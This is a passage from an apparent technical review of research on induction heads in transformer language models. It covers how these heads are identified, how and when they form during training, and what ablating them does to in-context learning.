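| GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE (Xu) | 124 million to 7 billion | Matching, then removal of the heads | 3 to 11 heads, depending on the model and cut-off |
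| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*) | 8 billion | Matching and copying, 95th percentile on both | 7 of 1,024 heads |
| OPT-66B (*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*) | 66 billion | Matching and copying | A small set of heads |

OPT-66B is the largest model in this table, but current models can be much larger. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters.

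### How many heads do the work

Xu's method gives smaller counts than a percentile cut-off because it also tests whether removing the heads stops induction. Each 256-token test sequence contained a random pair A B among filler and ended with A. Xu selected heads that attended to B at least 50 times as strongly as to a baseline position, then set their outputs to zero.

Xu defines the baseline as attention spread evenly over the other positions. This cannot be right, because the ratio could then never exceed 255, and some reported values for previous-token heads are in the millions. If Xu instead divided by each head's average attention to the other positions, a ratio of 50 means the head gives B about 16% of its attention.

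Up to six heads passed this test in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and 11 passed in Pythia 410M. The three largest models needed only three or four. One of them, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The table gives the share of sequences in which B was the model's top prediction.

| Model | Full model | Without induction heads | Without previous-token heads | Without random heads |
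|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% (3 removed) | 0.00% (8 removed) | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% (3 removed) | 0.00% (9 removed) | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 4.80% | 0.00% (4 removed) | 0.30% (8 removed) | 1.30% |

These accuracies are very low to begin with: OLMo's 1% is 20 correct out of 2,000 sequences. The random controls are also noisy. When Xu repeated them for a larger set of heads in Pythia 1B, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 36%, against 4.05% for the intact model. In OLMoE, removing random heads reduced accuracy nearly three quarters as much as removing the induction heads. A test on ordinary web text gives stronger evidence for OLMoE's four heads. At positions where the next token had already appeared in the text, removing them reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads.

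The small counts also depend on the cut-off. Three heads account for 94% of the accuracy in Pythia 1B, but bringing accuracy to zero takes 11. In OLMo 1B, two heads account for the full effect. Xu concludes that the circuit does not grow in proportion to the number of heads. The results fit that conclusion, but they cover only a few models of modest size, with one trained copy of each.

### Models that share or compress keys and values

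In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values, while in *grouped-query attention*, several heads share keys and values to save memory but keep separate queries. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared the Pythia models, which use standard attention, with the grouped-query Qwen2.5 models. On random sequences similar to Xu's, removing 22 heads from Pythia-1.4B and 28 from Pythia-6.9B cut induction performance by 80%. In Qwen2.5, removing two heads was enough for the same drop at 0.5 billion parameters, and removing six was enough at 1.5 and 7 billion.

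Venkatesh attributes this to the shared values, but the models also differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe. Part of the gap may come from how removed heads are counted. If removing a head means zeroing its shared values, each removal disables a group of six or seven heads in the Qwen2.5 models. A controlled test would train the same model with and without grouping.

Xu counted how often B was the top prediction, while Venkatesh measured the loss on B. This difference could explain why the counts for Pythia also look inconsistent with Xu's finding that removing three heads nearly eliminated induction in Pythia 1B. For Pythia-1.4B, the loss was 5.8 nats better than chance, which made B about 345 times as probable as chance. If chance means an even spread over 50,000 tokens, the typical probability of B was still below 1%. Removing a few heads can therefore stop B from ranking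 first while leaving it far more probable than a random token.

The same difference may explain conflicting results on Pythia-160M. Venkatesh concluded that the model has no working induction circuit, because it did 7.7 nats worse than chance and removing heads made little difference. Xu reports that removing two heads cut accuracy from 4.7% to 0.05%, and *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found high prefix-matching scores concentrated in a few of the model's heads. A model can rank B first in one sequence out of twenty and still have an average loss far worse than chance, if it is confidently wrong in many of the others. Pythia-160M probably has induction heads, but they do not make it good at this test.

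*Multi-head latent attention*, which DeepSeek-V2 introduced, compresses the information for keys and values into one short vector that all heads in a layer share. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 24-layer model of this kind with 114 million parameters. All five heads they classified as induction heads were in layer 12, and they suggest that the shared vector encourages these heads to form in one layer. The evidence for this is weak, because the heads scored only 0.19 to 0.25, on children's stories instead of random tokens, and the study had no matching model with standard attention. Induction heads in the small attention-only models of 2022 also formed in a single layer, without any compression.

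For the two-layer circuit to work in such a model, the previous token's identity must pass through the compressed vector. S and colleagues tested whether that vector contains the current token, its part of speech and its position, among other things, but not whether it contains the previous token.

### Matching more than one token

Olsson and colleagues often saw heads that match several preceding tokens at once. In another comment on their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described testing this in two-layer attention-only models. He replaced an induction head's attention pattern with an idealised one that attends only to exact matches of the current token, or to the first token in the text. This recovered about 65% of the loss difference caused by removing the head. Including matches of two tokens recovered another 10%.

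*In-Context Language Learning* (2024) calls the general version of an induction head an *n-gram head*. It attends to position j if the n tokens before j match the last n tokens of the text. An ordinary induction head is the case n = 1. For example, if a text contains "red car stopped" and "blue car turned" and now ends in "red car", a head with n = 1 attends to both "stopped" and "turned", while a head with n = 2 attends only to "stopped".

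The paper studied how models learn artificial languages from examples in their context, and found that transformers use heads of this kind. It then built n-gram heads into models trained on natural text. In a transformer, this lowered perplexity (e to the power of the loss) by 6.7%, which is a drop in loss of about 0.07 nats. In GLA, an architecture whose form of attention needs less computation, heads for several values of n improved perplexity four times as much as heads for n = 1 alone. Longer matches are clearly useful, but the transformer's gain suggests that it had not learned to exploit them fully by itself.

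The standard prefix-matching score does not distinguish these heads from simpler ones. When a whole sequence repeats, almost every position in the second copy matches the first over many tokens, so heads with n = 1 and n = 3 both score well. In the sequences Xu and Venkatesh used, only one token matches. A head that responds strongly only to longer matches would contribute little there, which may partly explain why the models did so poorly.

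### The link to previous-token heads

Some work has directly studied the connection between previous-token heads and the keys of induction heads in GPT-2. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) uses the prompt "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", which GPT-2 continues with "athan", to measure how much of this behaviour the minimal two-head circuit explains. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines K-composition between a previous-token head in layer 4 and an induction head in layer 5.

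For larger models, the evidence comes mainly from removing previous-token heads, which reduced induction accuracy to between 0% and 0.3% in Xu's three largest models. The result is clearest in Pythia 1B, where none of the removed heads was also an induction head. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, some of the removed heads were also induction heads. Xu lists the same control results for removing eight or nine previous-token heads as for removing three or four induction heads, although the two experiments should require different controls. Removing other heads might have lowered accuracy similarly.

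Removing a whole head is an imprecise test because it also removes whatever else that head contributes. It does not show whether the induction heads received the information through their keys or their queries.

### Pointer arithmetic in GPT-2

Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, which they call *pointer arithmetic*. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream, so heads can copy positions as well as tokens. Suppose "urs" is at position 5, "ley" at position 6, and "urs" appears again at position 40. The mechanism works as follows:

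1. At position 40, an earlier head attends to position 5, because both hold "urs". *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) calls this a duplicate-token head.
2. The head's OV circuit copies the vector for position 5 into the residual stream at position 40.
3. The induction head forms its query from that vector. Its weights rotate the vector forward by one step, so the query now matches position 6.
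4. The key at position 6 contains that position's own vector. The head attends there and copies "ley".

This is Q-composition, because the earlier head changes the query. With p_m for the vector of the position that holds the earlier copy, the relevant term in the attention score for position j is

(W_OV^dup p_m)^T W_QK p_j

The term has to be large when j = m + 1. It contains no tokens, and the mechanism does not need a previous-token head. The head would still pass the behavioural test because it attends to the right token and copies it.

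The two mechanisms should behave differently when the current token has already appeared more than once. A duplicate-token head that attends equally to two earlier copies adds the average of their position vectors, so each correct position gets half the usual score. Suppose a single match scores 8 above the other 99 positions and so receives about 97% of the attention. With two matches, the duplicate-token mechanism scores each 4 above the rest, and the pair receives about 53%. With K-composition, each match keeps its full score, and the pair receives about 98%. A real model might offset the lower score, but comparing a head's attention on texts with one and two earlier copies would be one way to test which mechanism it uses.

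Evidence that GPT-2 relies on pointer arithmetic is still limited. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identified five heads in GPT-2's early layers whose outputs carry information about position. Pointer arithmetic requires such heads, but these five encode the position of the current token, and the mechanism needs the position of an earlier copy of that token. GPT-2 also has the heads for K-composition, so it may well use both K-composition and pointer arithmetic.

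### Rotary embeddings

Many newer models, including Pythia and Llama 3, use *rotary position embeddings* (RoPE). These rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so attention scores depend on how far apart two tokens are. RoPE adds no position vectors to the residual stream, so pointer arithmetic has none ready-made to copy, but it is still possible. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) uses a theorem that one attention layer and one MLP can reconstruct every token's position, even without position embeddings, and builds a three-layer induction circuit on it. This proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them.

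RoPE does provide what a previous-token head needs. Suppose a pair of numbers rotates by an angle θ per position, and the head has learned an offset that makes the score highest one step back. The score d steps back is then proportional to cos(θ(d − 1)). If θ is 1 radian, the score two steps back is 54% of the maximum. If θ is 0.01, it is 99.995%, and the head can hardly distinguish the two positions. Previous-token heads should therefore rely on the fast rotations. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) cites a study that found this in Gemma-7B, which uses fast rotations for heads that attend by position and slow ones for meaning. It also says that earlier theoretical work on induction heads neglected RoPE's contribution. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) separates the question of how a model builds its previous-token heads from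 the question of what those heads do.

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) provides evidence that attention heads with the same behaviour can differ internally. The strongest previous-token heads ranked in the bottom quarter of their model on a measure of each head's mathematical structure when the model used learned positions or ALiBi, which penalises attention to distant tokens, but in the top fifth when it used RoPE.

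The same paper has the most precise test of the wiring in larger models. The researchers went through all the heads in three RoPE models, disabling one component of a head's attention scores at a time. In Pythia-410M, they show that this flattens the peak at the previous token for the most important head. The loss on induction rose most when they did this to the strongest or second-strongest previous-token head:

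| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Equivalent probability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.52 | 2.24 | 59% and 11% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.56 | 1.11 | 57% and 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30 | 0.91 | 74% and 40% |

In Pythia-410M this was head 2 in layer 5, which Xu had also identified as the model's most selective previous-token head. The remaining probabilities are far above chance, particularly in Llama-3-8B, so the models must have other previous-token heads or other ways of finding a match.

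There is causal evidence that induction depends on previous-token heads in models of up to 8 billion parameters, although one such head may account for only part of the effect. The most natural explanation is that these heads act through the induction heads' keys, as in the two-layer model, but these experiments do not separate keys from queries. Researchers could separate them by patching only the connection from a previous-token head to an induction head's keys. For the 13-billion-parameter model and OPT-66B, the evidence covers only what the heads attend to and copy.

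## When induction heads form during training

Olsson and colleagues could not analyze how induction heads worked internally in their larger models, so they compared how small and large models develop. They saved snapshots of each model during training and measured each one. Induction heads formed within a short period early in training, and the models' use of context improved sharply in the same period. They call this the *phase change*.

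### What changes, and when

The study followed 34 models, each through a single training run. In models with more than one layer, the phase change happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, which was about 1 to 2% of the way through training for the large models. The token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. Before the change, the loss largely stopped improving after the 50th token of a text, but afterwards it kept falling as the text went on.

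The phase change also appears in the ordinary training loss as a "bump", where the loss briefly falls more steeply than just before or after. Most skills that interest people, such as arithmetic, are too rare in text to visibly affect an average over so many tokens. A visible bump therefore suggests that the model's predictions changed at many points in the text.

To see how the predictions changed, Olsson and colleagues recorded every snapshot's loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text. They used principal component analysis to reduce these 10,000 losses to the two directions in which the snapshots differed most. On a plot of these two directions, each model's path through training turns abruptly at the phase change. In the *Harry Potter* passage, most of the changes were at repeated tokens. For example, the models became much better at finishing "Dursleys", as one would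 expect if induction heads were responsible.

One-layer models showed none of this. They formed no induction heads, their loss curve had no bump, and their token-loss difference stayed small.

### How closely the events coincide

The timing is well documented for the small models, which had one to six layers, because each had 200 snapshots about 50 million tokens apart. The six full-scale models had only 14 or 15 snapshots each, and the number of training steps roughly doubled from one snapshot to the next. For most of these models, the snapshots nearest the phase change fell at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one was taken during the phase change. These snapshots show that the induction heads and the improvement both appeared early in training, but they are too far apart to show whether the two appeared at the same moment.

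The paper also gives inconsistent windows for the phase change, 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in its main argument but approximately 1 to 3 billion for the small models in its technical notes. The earlier window overlaps with the first 1.5 billion tokens, when the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was gradually increasing. This raises the possibility that the learning rate schedule caused the phase change. The schedule alone is unlikely to have caused it, because one-layer models did not go through the change, but it may have affected the timing.

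Most of the models also saw the same text in the same order, so it is less surprising that they changed at similar times. As a check, Olsson and colleagues trained another set of small models only on books and found the same pattern.

The main objection is that something else could have caused both events. Models may learn at this point to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. More than 75% of the final token-loss difference forms during the phase change, but induction heads might account for only part of that. Olsson and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and they consider their case stronger for the phase change than for the end of training, since other mechanisms could take over later.

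### Smeared keys

They tested the connection by making induction heads easier to form. An induction head normally depends on a previous-token head for its keys. In the *smeared-key* models, each head can mix neighbouring keys itself:

k̃_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here k_j is the ordinary key at position j, and k̃_j is the key the head uses instead. Each head learns its own number α, which the function σ converts into a value between 0 and 1. If σ(α) is 0.2, the key the head uses at "ley" is 20% the ordinary key for "ley" and 80% the ordinary key for "urs". When "urs" appears again, its query can match this mixed key, which makes the head attend to "ley". No other head is involved, so one layer is enough.

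If induction heads cause the improvement, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and two-layer models with smeared keys might go through it earlier than usual. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. In the experiment, the one-layer models went through the phase change, and the two-layer models went through it earlier than ordinary two-layer models.

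A one-layer model with smeared keys got better at using context as soon as it could form induction heads. It has no layers to combine, so this is good evidence against the idea that the improvement in small models comes from learning to combine layers. But smeared keys give every head access to the previous token, so some of the improvement may come from heads that look for a particular pair of tokens, such as "New York".

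The experiment is much weaker evidence about large models. Although the paper's main argument refers to "two-layer and larger models", its smeared-key models have only one or two layers. The experiment shows that induction heads are sufficient to produce the improvement in a very small model. A large model has many more heads and can combine them in ways a small one cannot, so other mechanisms could form during the same part of training and contribute more. Olsson and colleagues therefore rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones.

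### Why the token-loss difference stays the same

The token-loss difference settles at about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model. This is strange because larger models are generally much better at using their prompts.

Olsson and colleagues also compared the loss at the 8,192nd token, the last in the context, with the loss at various earlier positions. The differences between models remained small, so the choice of the 50th and 500th tokens doesn't explain the similarity. By some of these measures, small models gained slightly more from context than large ones.

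Their explanation is that large models gain almost all their advantage over small models at the start of a text, mostly within the first ten tokens. Large models know more about the world, so they may need less context to work out what kind of text they are reading. After those first tokens, models of all sizes reduce their loss by about the same amount.

Suppose a small model's loss falls from 3.4 at the 50th token to 3.0 at the 500th, while a large model's falls from 2.4 to 2.0. The typical probability of the correct token rises from 3.3% to 5.0% in the small model and from 9.1% to 13.5% in the large one. Both losses fall by 0.4 nats, but the large model starts from a lower loss, which probably makes the same reduction harder.

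This does not explain why the greater difficulty and the greater ability should cancel out so exactly. Olsson and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the two may not have to cancel. If what a model learns from context overlaps little with what it can learn in other ways, the remaining gain does not become harder to achieve as the model improves.

The constant value is therefore weak evidence that small and large models use the same mechanism, or that a model keeps the same mechanism throughout training. Yin and Steinhardt, for example, found that some induction heads later become function vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate.

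### Why induction heads form suddenly

One likely reason is that the parts of the circuit are of little use until all of them are in place. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* tested this in two-layer attention-only models on a synthetic task. Each sequence contained two labelled images, then a third image of the same class as one of them. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to find the third image's label in the context. At first it guessed between the two labels and was right half the time. After a long plateau, its accuracy rose quickly to almost 100%.

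A simple equation can produce a similar curve. Suppose three parts have strengths a, b and c, and the model succeeds only when their product is 1, so that its loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then changes a at the rate

bc(1 − abc)

If all three strengths are 0.1, this rate is about 0.01, and the model hardly improves. Once they reach 0.5, the rate is 0.22, about 22 times as high. But if b and c are 1 from the start, the rate is 1 − a, so learning is fastest at the beginning and there is no plateau.

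The researchers looked for such parts by *clamping*, which means fixing some of the circuit's computations at their ideal values throughout training and observing how the model learns the rest. Giving the model perfect attention to the previous token had little effect on the learning curve. When they supplied the complete output of a previous-token head, the sudden improvement took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. When they supplied everything except copying, the loss fell smoothly from the start. They concluded that three parts have to develop together: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the attended token.

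Learning to copy can delay the whole circuit, though earlier explanations mostly overlooked copying because it seemed easy. When there were more possible labels, the model took longer to learn copying but not matching, while more classes of images slowed matching but not copying. The researchers suggest that a larger vocabulary might therefore delay induction heads in language models, but they tested only the image task.

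*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* arrives at the same three parts mathematically. It proves that 19 numbers describe all the weights of a simplified two-layer transformer throughout training, however large the model is, if the weights start at zero. In experiments, only three of these numbers became large, one for each part. When the researchers trained only these three, the induction head formed slightly sooner.

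The sudden change does not depend on language or distinct tokens. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, trained transformers on sequences of random vectors. The last vector was correlated with one earlier vector, and the model had to predict the vector that followed the earlier one, altered by a fixed transformation and some noise. Because the vectors were new each time, the model could not memorise pairs.

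The experiments covered models with 2 to 32 layers. Some settings prevented the model from learning, but every model that solved the task had strong previous-token and induction heads, and both appeared as the loss suddenly dropped. The task was designed to leave no easier solution, so the result shows that transformers readily learn this circuit when a task requires it, but not how strongly training on ordinary text favors it.

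Gonon and colleagues also studied training after the circuit has begun to work. They proved that, in a simplified attention model and under several technical conditions, training towards zero loss keeps increasing the weights in a fixed direction. Attention then concentrates more and more on the matching position. This is one way a model could develop the large attention margins that induction needs in long texts.

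### Predicting when they form in ordinary text

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on up to a billion tokens of natural-language web text. They also studied six public Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They defined the point of formation as the moment when the best head's prefix-matching score begins to rise rapidly.

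Formation depended on how much text the model processed in each update of its weights. This amount is the batch size B, the number of passages per update, multiplied by the context length C, the number of tokens in each passage. The number of updates before induction heads form is approximately

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

We multiply U by B × C to get the number of tokens. The table gives averages from three training runs for each setting of the 50-million-parameter model, converted from the reported logarithms.

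| Batch size | Context length | Updates before formation | Tokens before formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426 million |

With larger batches or longer contexts, induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens therefore isn't a general property of transformers. Olsson and colleagues found similar timing across model sizes partly because their models all processed about a million tokens per update in early training.

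Model size made no measurable difference to when induction heads formed once Aoyama and colleagues accounted for batch size and context length. A modest effect is still possible, because their 95% confidence interval for a tenfold larger model runs from 26% fewer to 33% more updates. All the models above 350 million parameters were Pythia models with the same batch size and context length, so the evidence for larger models comes from only one training set-up.

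The formula is also less precise than its 0.986 correlation with the observed number of tokens suggests. Both the predicted and observed figures include the number of tokens per update, which varied from about 500 to 2 million. In tests on models left out of the fit, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation in the number of updates. It overestimates the benefit of very large batches. The formula predicts 40% fewer updates when the batch grows from 128 to 512, but the table shows only 16% fewer.

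The formula doesn't fit the small models of 2022 well either. They processed 128 contexts of 8,192 tokens per update, for which the formula predicts formation at about 375 million tokens. The 2022 paper gives two ranges for the phase change, and even the earlier one begins at about a billion tokens. The models' contexts were longer than any used to fit the formula, and their learning rate increased over 1.5 billion tokens, compared with about 10 million in the newer experiments. This slower increase may well have delayed the formation of induction heads.

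The effect of context length seems to contradict *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. In that paper's synthetic task, the required training time grows with the square of the context length. But the model in that task makes only one prediction per sequence, so a longer context adds wrong items to search through without adding predictions to learn from. In ordinary text, the model predicts every token, and longer passages also contain more repetition. Aoyama and colleagues think these advantages outweigh the harder search in their experiments.

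A model that forms induction heads after fewer updates is not always better. With a context length of 1,024 and training fixed at one billion tokens, the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64. Larger batches made the heads form after fewer updates but left the model with too few updates overall.

### How much repetition is needed

Induction is useful only if pairs of tokens repeat within a passage. In the web-text experiments, models with a context of 16 tokens or fewer formed no induction heads, and more than 95% of passages that short contain no repeated pair. To separate repetition from length, Aoyama and colleagues kept the context at 64 tokens and selected passages with or without repeated pairs. More repetition made the heads develop faster once they had started to form but did not significantly change when they started. When only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair,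 the heads did not form.

For finer control, the researchers generated artificial text from counts of how often each token follows another in web text, so it resembled natural language only from one token to the next. They then varied two properties. *Frequency* is the share of positions where the current token has appeared before. *Reliability* is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B and the second E by F, but the other two repeats are not followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

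Across 60 models, reliability mattered more than frequency. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, but not at a frequency of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.1, although repeated pairs are equally common in both cases. The likely reason is that at a reliability of 0.1, copying what came last time is wrong nine times out of ten. The boundary between success and failure is approximately

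reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If 10% of tokens are repeats, about 37% of them must continue as before. If only 1% are repeats, the figure is 89%.

In a further experiment with fully synthetic sequences, Aoyama and colleagues varied other features of the text. When each token was independent of the one before, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9, though other measures showed some induction-like behaviour. Close to the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when a few tokens were very common and most were rare, as in natural language, and when tokens also fell into categories whose members behaved alike. With more repetition, neither feature was necessary.

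Induction heads can also use the current text to estimate how likely each continuation is, as in *Attention with Markov*. Aoyama and colleagues describe work by Edelman and colleagues (2024) on how these *statistical induction heads* develop. The models were trained on Markov chains with two to eight symbols, whose rules kept changing, so they had to infer the current rules from context. They first treated all symbols as equally likely, then predicted whichever symbols were common in the context, and finally based their predictions on counts of what had followed the current symbol. Language models may not go through the same stages, because most pairs are rare in ordinary text, while every pair soon recurs many times when there are so few symbols.

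## What removing induction heads does to in-context learning

The timing of the phase change suggests that induction heads help models use their context, but it doesn't show how much of that ability depends on them. Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that these heads might produce "the actual majority" of in-context learning in large transformers, and they argued for this in models of any size.

Under the hypothesis, heads in large models would work in the same or a similar way to the two-layer circuit, but they could do fuzzy as well as literal copying, continuing a pattern even when the earlier passage only resembles the current one. The hypothesis concerns the token-loss difference, and it applies to few-shot accuracy only if the two measures are correlated.

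### How strong the 2022 evidence was

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They rated it strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational in large models. For the weaker claim that induction heads account for some in-context learning, they rated the evidence strong and causal in all the small models but only medium in the large ones. They called the overall case circumstantial.

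The evidence graded as strong comes from ablations. At many points in training, the researchers removed heads one at a time from their small models and recorded the change in the token-loss difference. The study includes more than 50,000 head ablations. In the attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

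Oddly, removing most of the other heads made the token-loss difference larger, probably because a model can often predict a token from either general knowledge or the context. Suppose the model's loss on a token is 2 nats without the relevant context and 1 nat with it, so the context reduces the loss by 1 nat. If removing a head damages the model's general knowledge and raises the loss without context to 3 nats, the context now reduces the loss by 2 nats. The token-loss difference can therefore rise after an ablation even when the model has become worse.

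The results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. In an attention-only model, in-context learning has to be roughly a sum of contributions from heads, but with MLPs it can also come from interactions between heads and MLPs. Removing one head at a time also understates the importance of heads that do similar work, because the others remain. Some results were strange. For example, removing one induction head in the six-layer model with MLPs had the opposite effect to removing the others.

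Olsson and colleagues ran no such ablations on their full-scale models. They point out that the compute needed to test every head grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, because larger models have more heads and each test takes longer. A model with a thousand times as many parameters takes about 10,000 times as much compute to test. Later researchers avoided most of this computation by removing groups of heads and comparing the result with that of removing random heads.

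Olsson and colleagues' 2022 case for large models rests partly on their similarity to small ones. Both go through the same phase change and reach about the same token-loss difference, and the researchers suggested that a change in mechanism would have shown up in their measurements. But they did not compare few-shot accuracy across model sizes, and later work found a change in that measure.

### Ablations in models with 8 to 66 billion parameters

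*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* examined OPT-66B, but it did not remove the induction heads as a group. The researchers ranked all 4,608 heads by their importance on 14 tasks, including science questions and common-sense reasoning. Testing each head separately would have taken too long, so they estimated its importance from gradients:

importance of head h = average of |A_h · ∂L/∂A_h|

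A_h is the head's output and L is the loss on the correct answer. The product approximates how much the loss would change if the head's output were zero. Because of the absolute value, a head that makes the predictions worse also counts as important.

They then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. Average accuracy hardly changed until they had removed about 70% of the heads, leaving about 1,400. Mostly the same heads were important across tasks, and the model's induction heads overlapped with them to varying degrees.

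This overlap fits the 2022 hypothesis but does not test it, because a head can be good at prefix matching and matter to a task for another reason. Many of the tasks also depend partly on knowledge from training. The study's definition of in-context learning includes prompts without worked examples, so a head that is important by this measure may have little to do with learning from examples.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ran a more direct test in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from Llama-3-8B (about 10 or 31 heads) and InternLM2-20B. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average on ordinary English text. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, because some layers matter more than others regardless of what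 their heads do.

Some of their tasks used letter patterns. Each worked example was a short sequence labeled "Foo" if it followed the pattern and "Bar" if it was random. In the repetition task, "Q A Q A" is Foo and "F I O E" is Bar. In other tasks, the label depended on the categories of two words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. For these, the researchers left out examples that shared a word with the new item, so "mango monkey" could not appear as an example if the model had to label "mango shark". The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy with ten examples, where guessing would give 50%.

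| Task | Full model | Without 1% induction heads | Without 1% random heads | Without 3% induction heads | Without 3% random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (Q A Q A) | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 50.7% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs, first set | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
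| Word pairs, second set | 99.4% | 94.9% | 98.8% | 67.2% | 97.7% |

Removing about ten heads took the model from solving the repetition task to doing little better than chance. Going from five to ten examples raised the full model's accuracy on this task from 67% to 91%, but without those heads accuracy stayed at about 60%. Crosbie and Shutova report that removing induction heads brought few-shot performance on standard language tasks close to the level without examples.

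They also tested whether the heads' attention pattern was responsible. They left the heads in place but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one. Doing this to the top 3% of heads reproduced between 57% and 95% of the drop in the five tasks above. Much of these heads' effect therefore comes from something like induction, though on the word pairs a good part comes from something else.

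These results are strong evidence for fuzzy copying in a model of ordinary size. But the tasks suit induction heads particularly well, because the correct answer is always a label that appears in the prompt. A head can succeed by finding a similar example and copying its label, which would not be enough if the answer appeared nowhere in the prompt.

### Function vector heads

Few-shot prompts can also work through *function vectors*, which represent the task itself. If a prompt pairs countries with capitals, some heads, called *function vector heads*, produce an output that amounts to "name the capital", and later layers use it to find the answer.

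Yin and Steinhardt identified them using the method from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They first averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that Greece might go with Beijing and China with Athens, which leaves the model without a clear demonstration of the task. Finally, they ran the model on a shuffled prompt while replacing one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer:

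score = P(correct answer, with replacement) − P(correct answer, without replacement)

If the replacement raises the probability of "Cairo" after "Egypt" from 4% to 10%, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. The average comes from prompts about many countries, so it must carry something those prompts have in common, not just the word "Cairo".

Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by this score as function vector heads. When they added these heads' average outputs to the residual stream a third of the way through the model, they recovered most of the accuracy lost by shuffling, except in Pythia 2.8B. This makes it much more plausible that the heads encode the task rather than just being active during it.

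Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly different heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both prefix-matching score and function vector score, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores are correlated. Function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for prefix matching, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vector score. Ablating heads with high prefix-matching scores may therefore also remove heads that encode the task.

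### Separating the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of each model's heads by replacing each removed head's output with its average over the task prompts. They calculated function vector scores on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, so heads chosen by those scores could not gain an advantage from being tested on the same tasks.

They first removed the top induction heads or the top function vector heads without regard to overlap between the two groups. Removing function vector heads harmed in-context learning more than removing induction heads did, particularly in larger models, but removing induction heads still did more harm than removing random ones. As they removed more heads, the two effects became more similar, as one would expect if the two groups increasingly overlapped.

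They then repeated the experiment with a control for this overlap. When removing induction heads, they kept every head in the top 2% for function vectors, and when removing function vector heads, they kept the top 2% for prefix matching. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had similar effects, and the gap grew with model size. The results held when they replaced a head's output with zeros or with another head's output.

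Yin and Steinhardt conclude that earlier studies, including the one by Crosbie and Shutova, may have attributed to induction heads effects that came from heads that also encode tasks. This is plausible because Crosbie and Shutova chose heads by prefix matching alone. But if a head does both induction and task encoding, sparing it in the control preserves both functions. The experiment therefore shows that larger models can do without heads that score highly only for induction, but not that they can do without induction.

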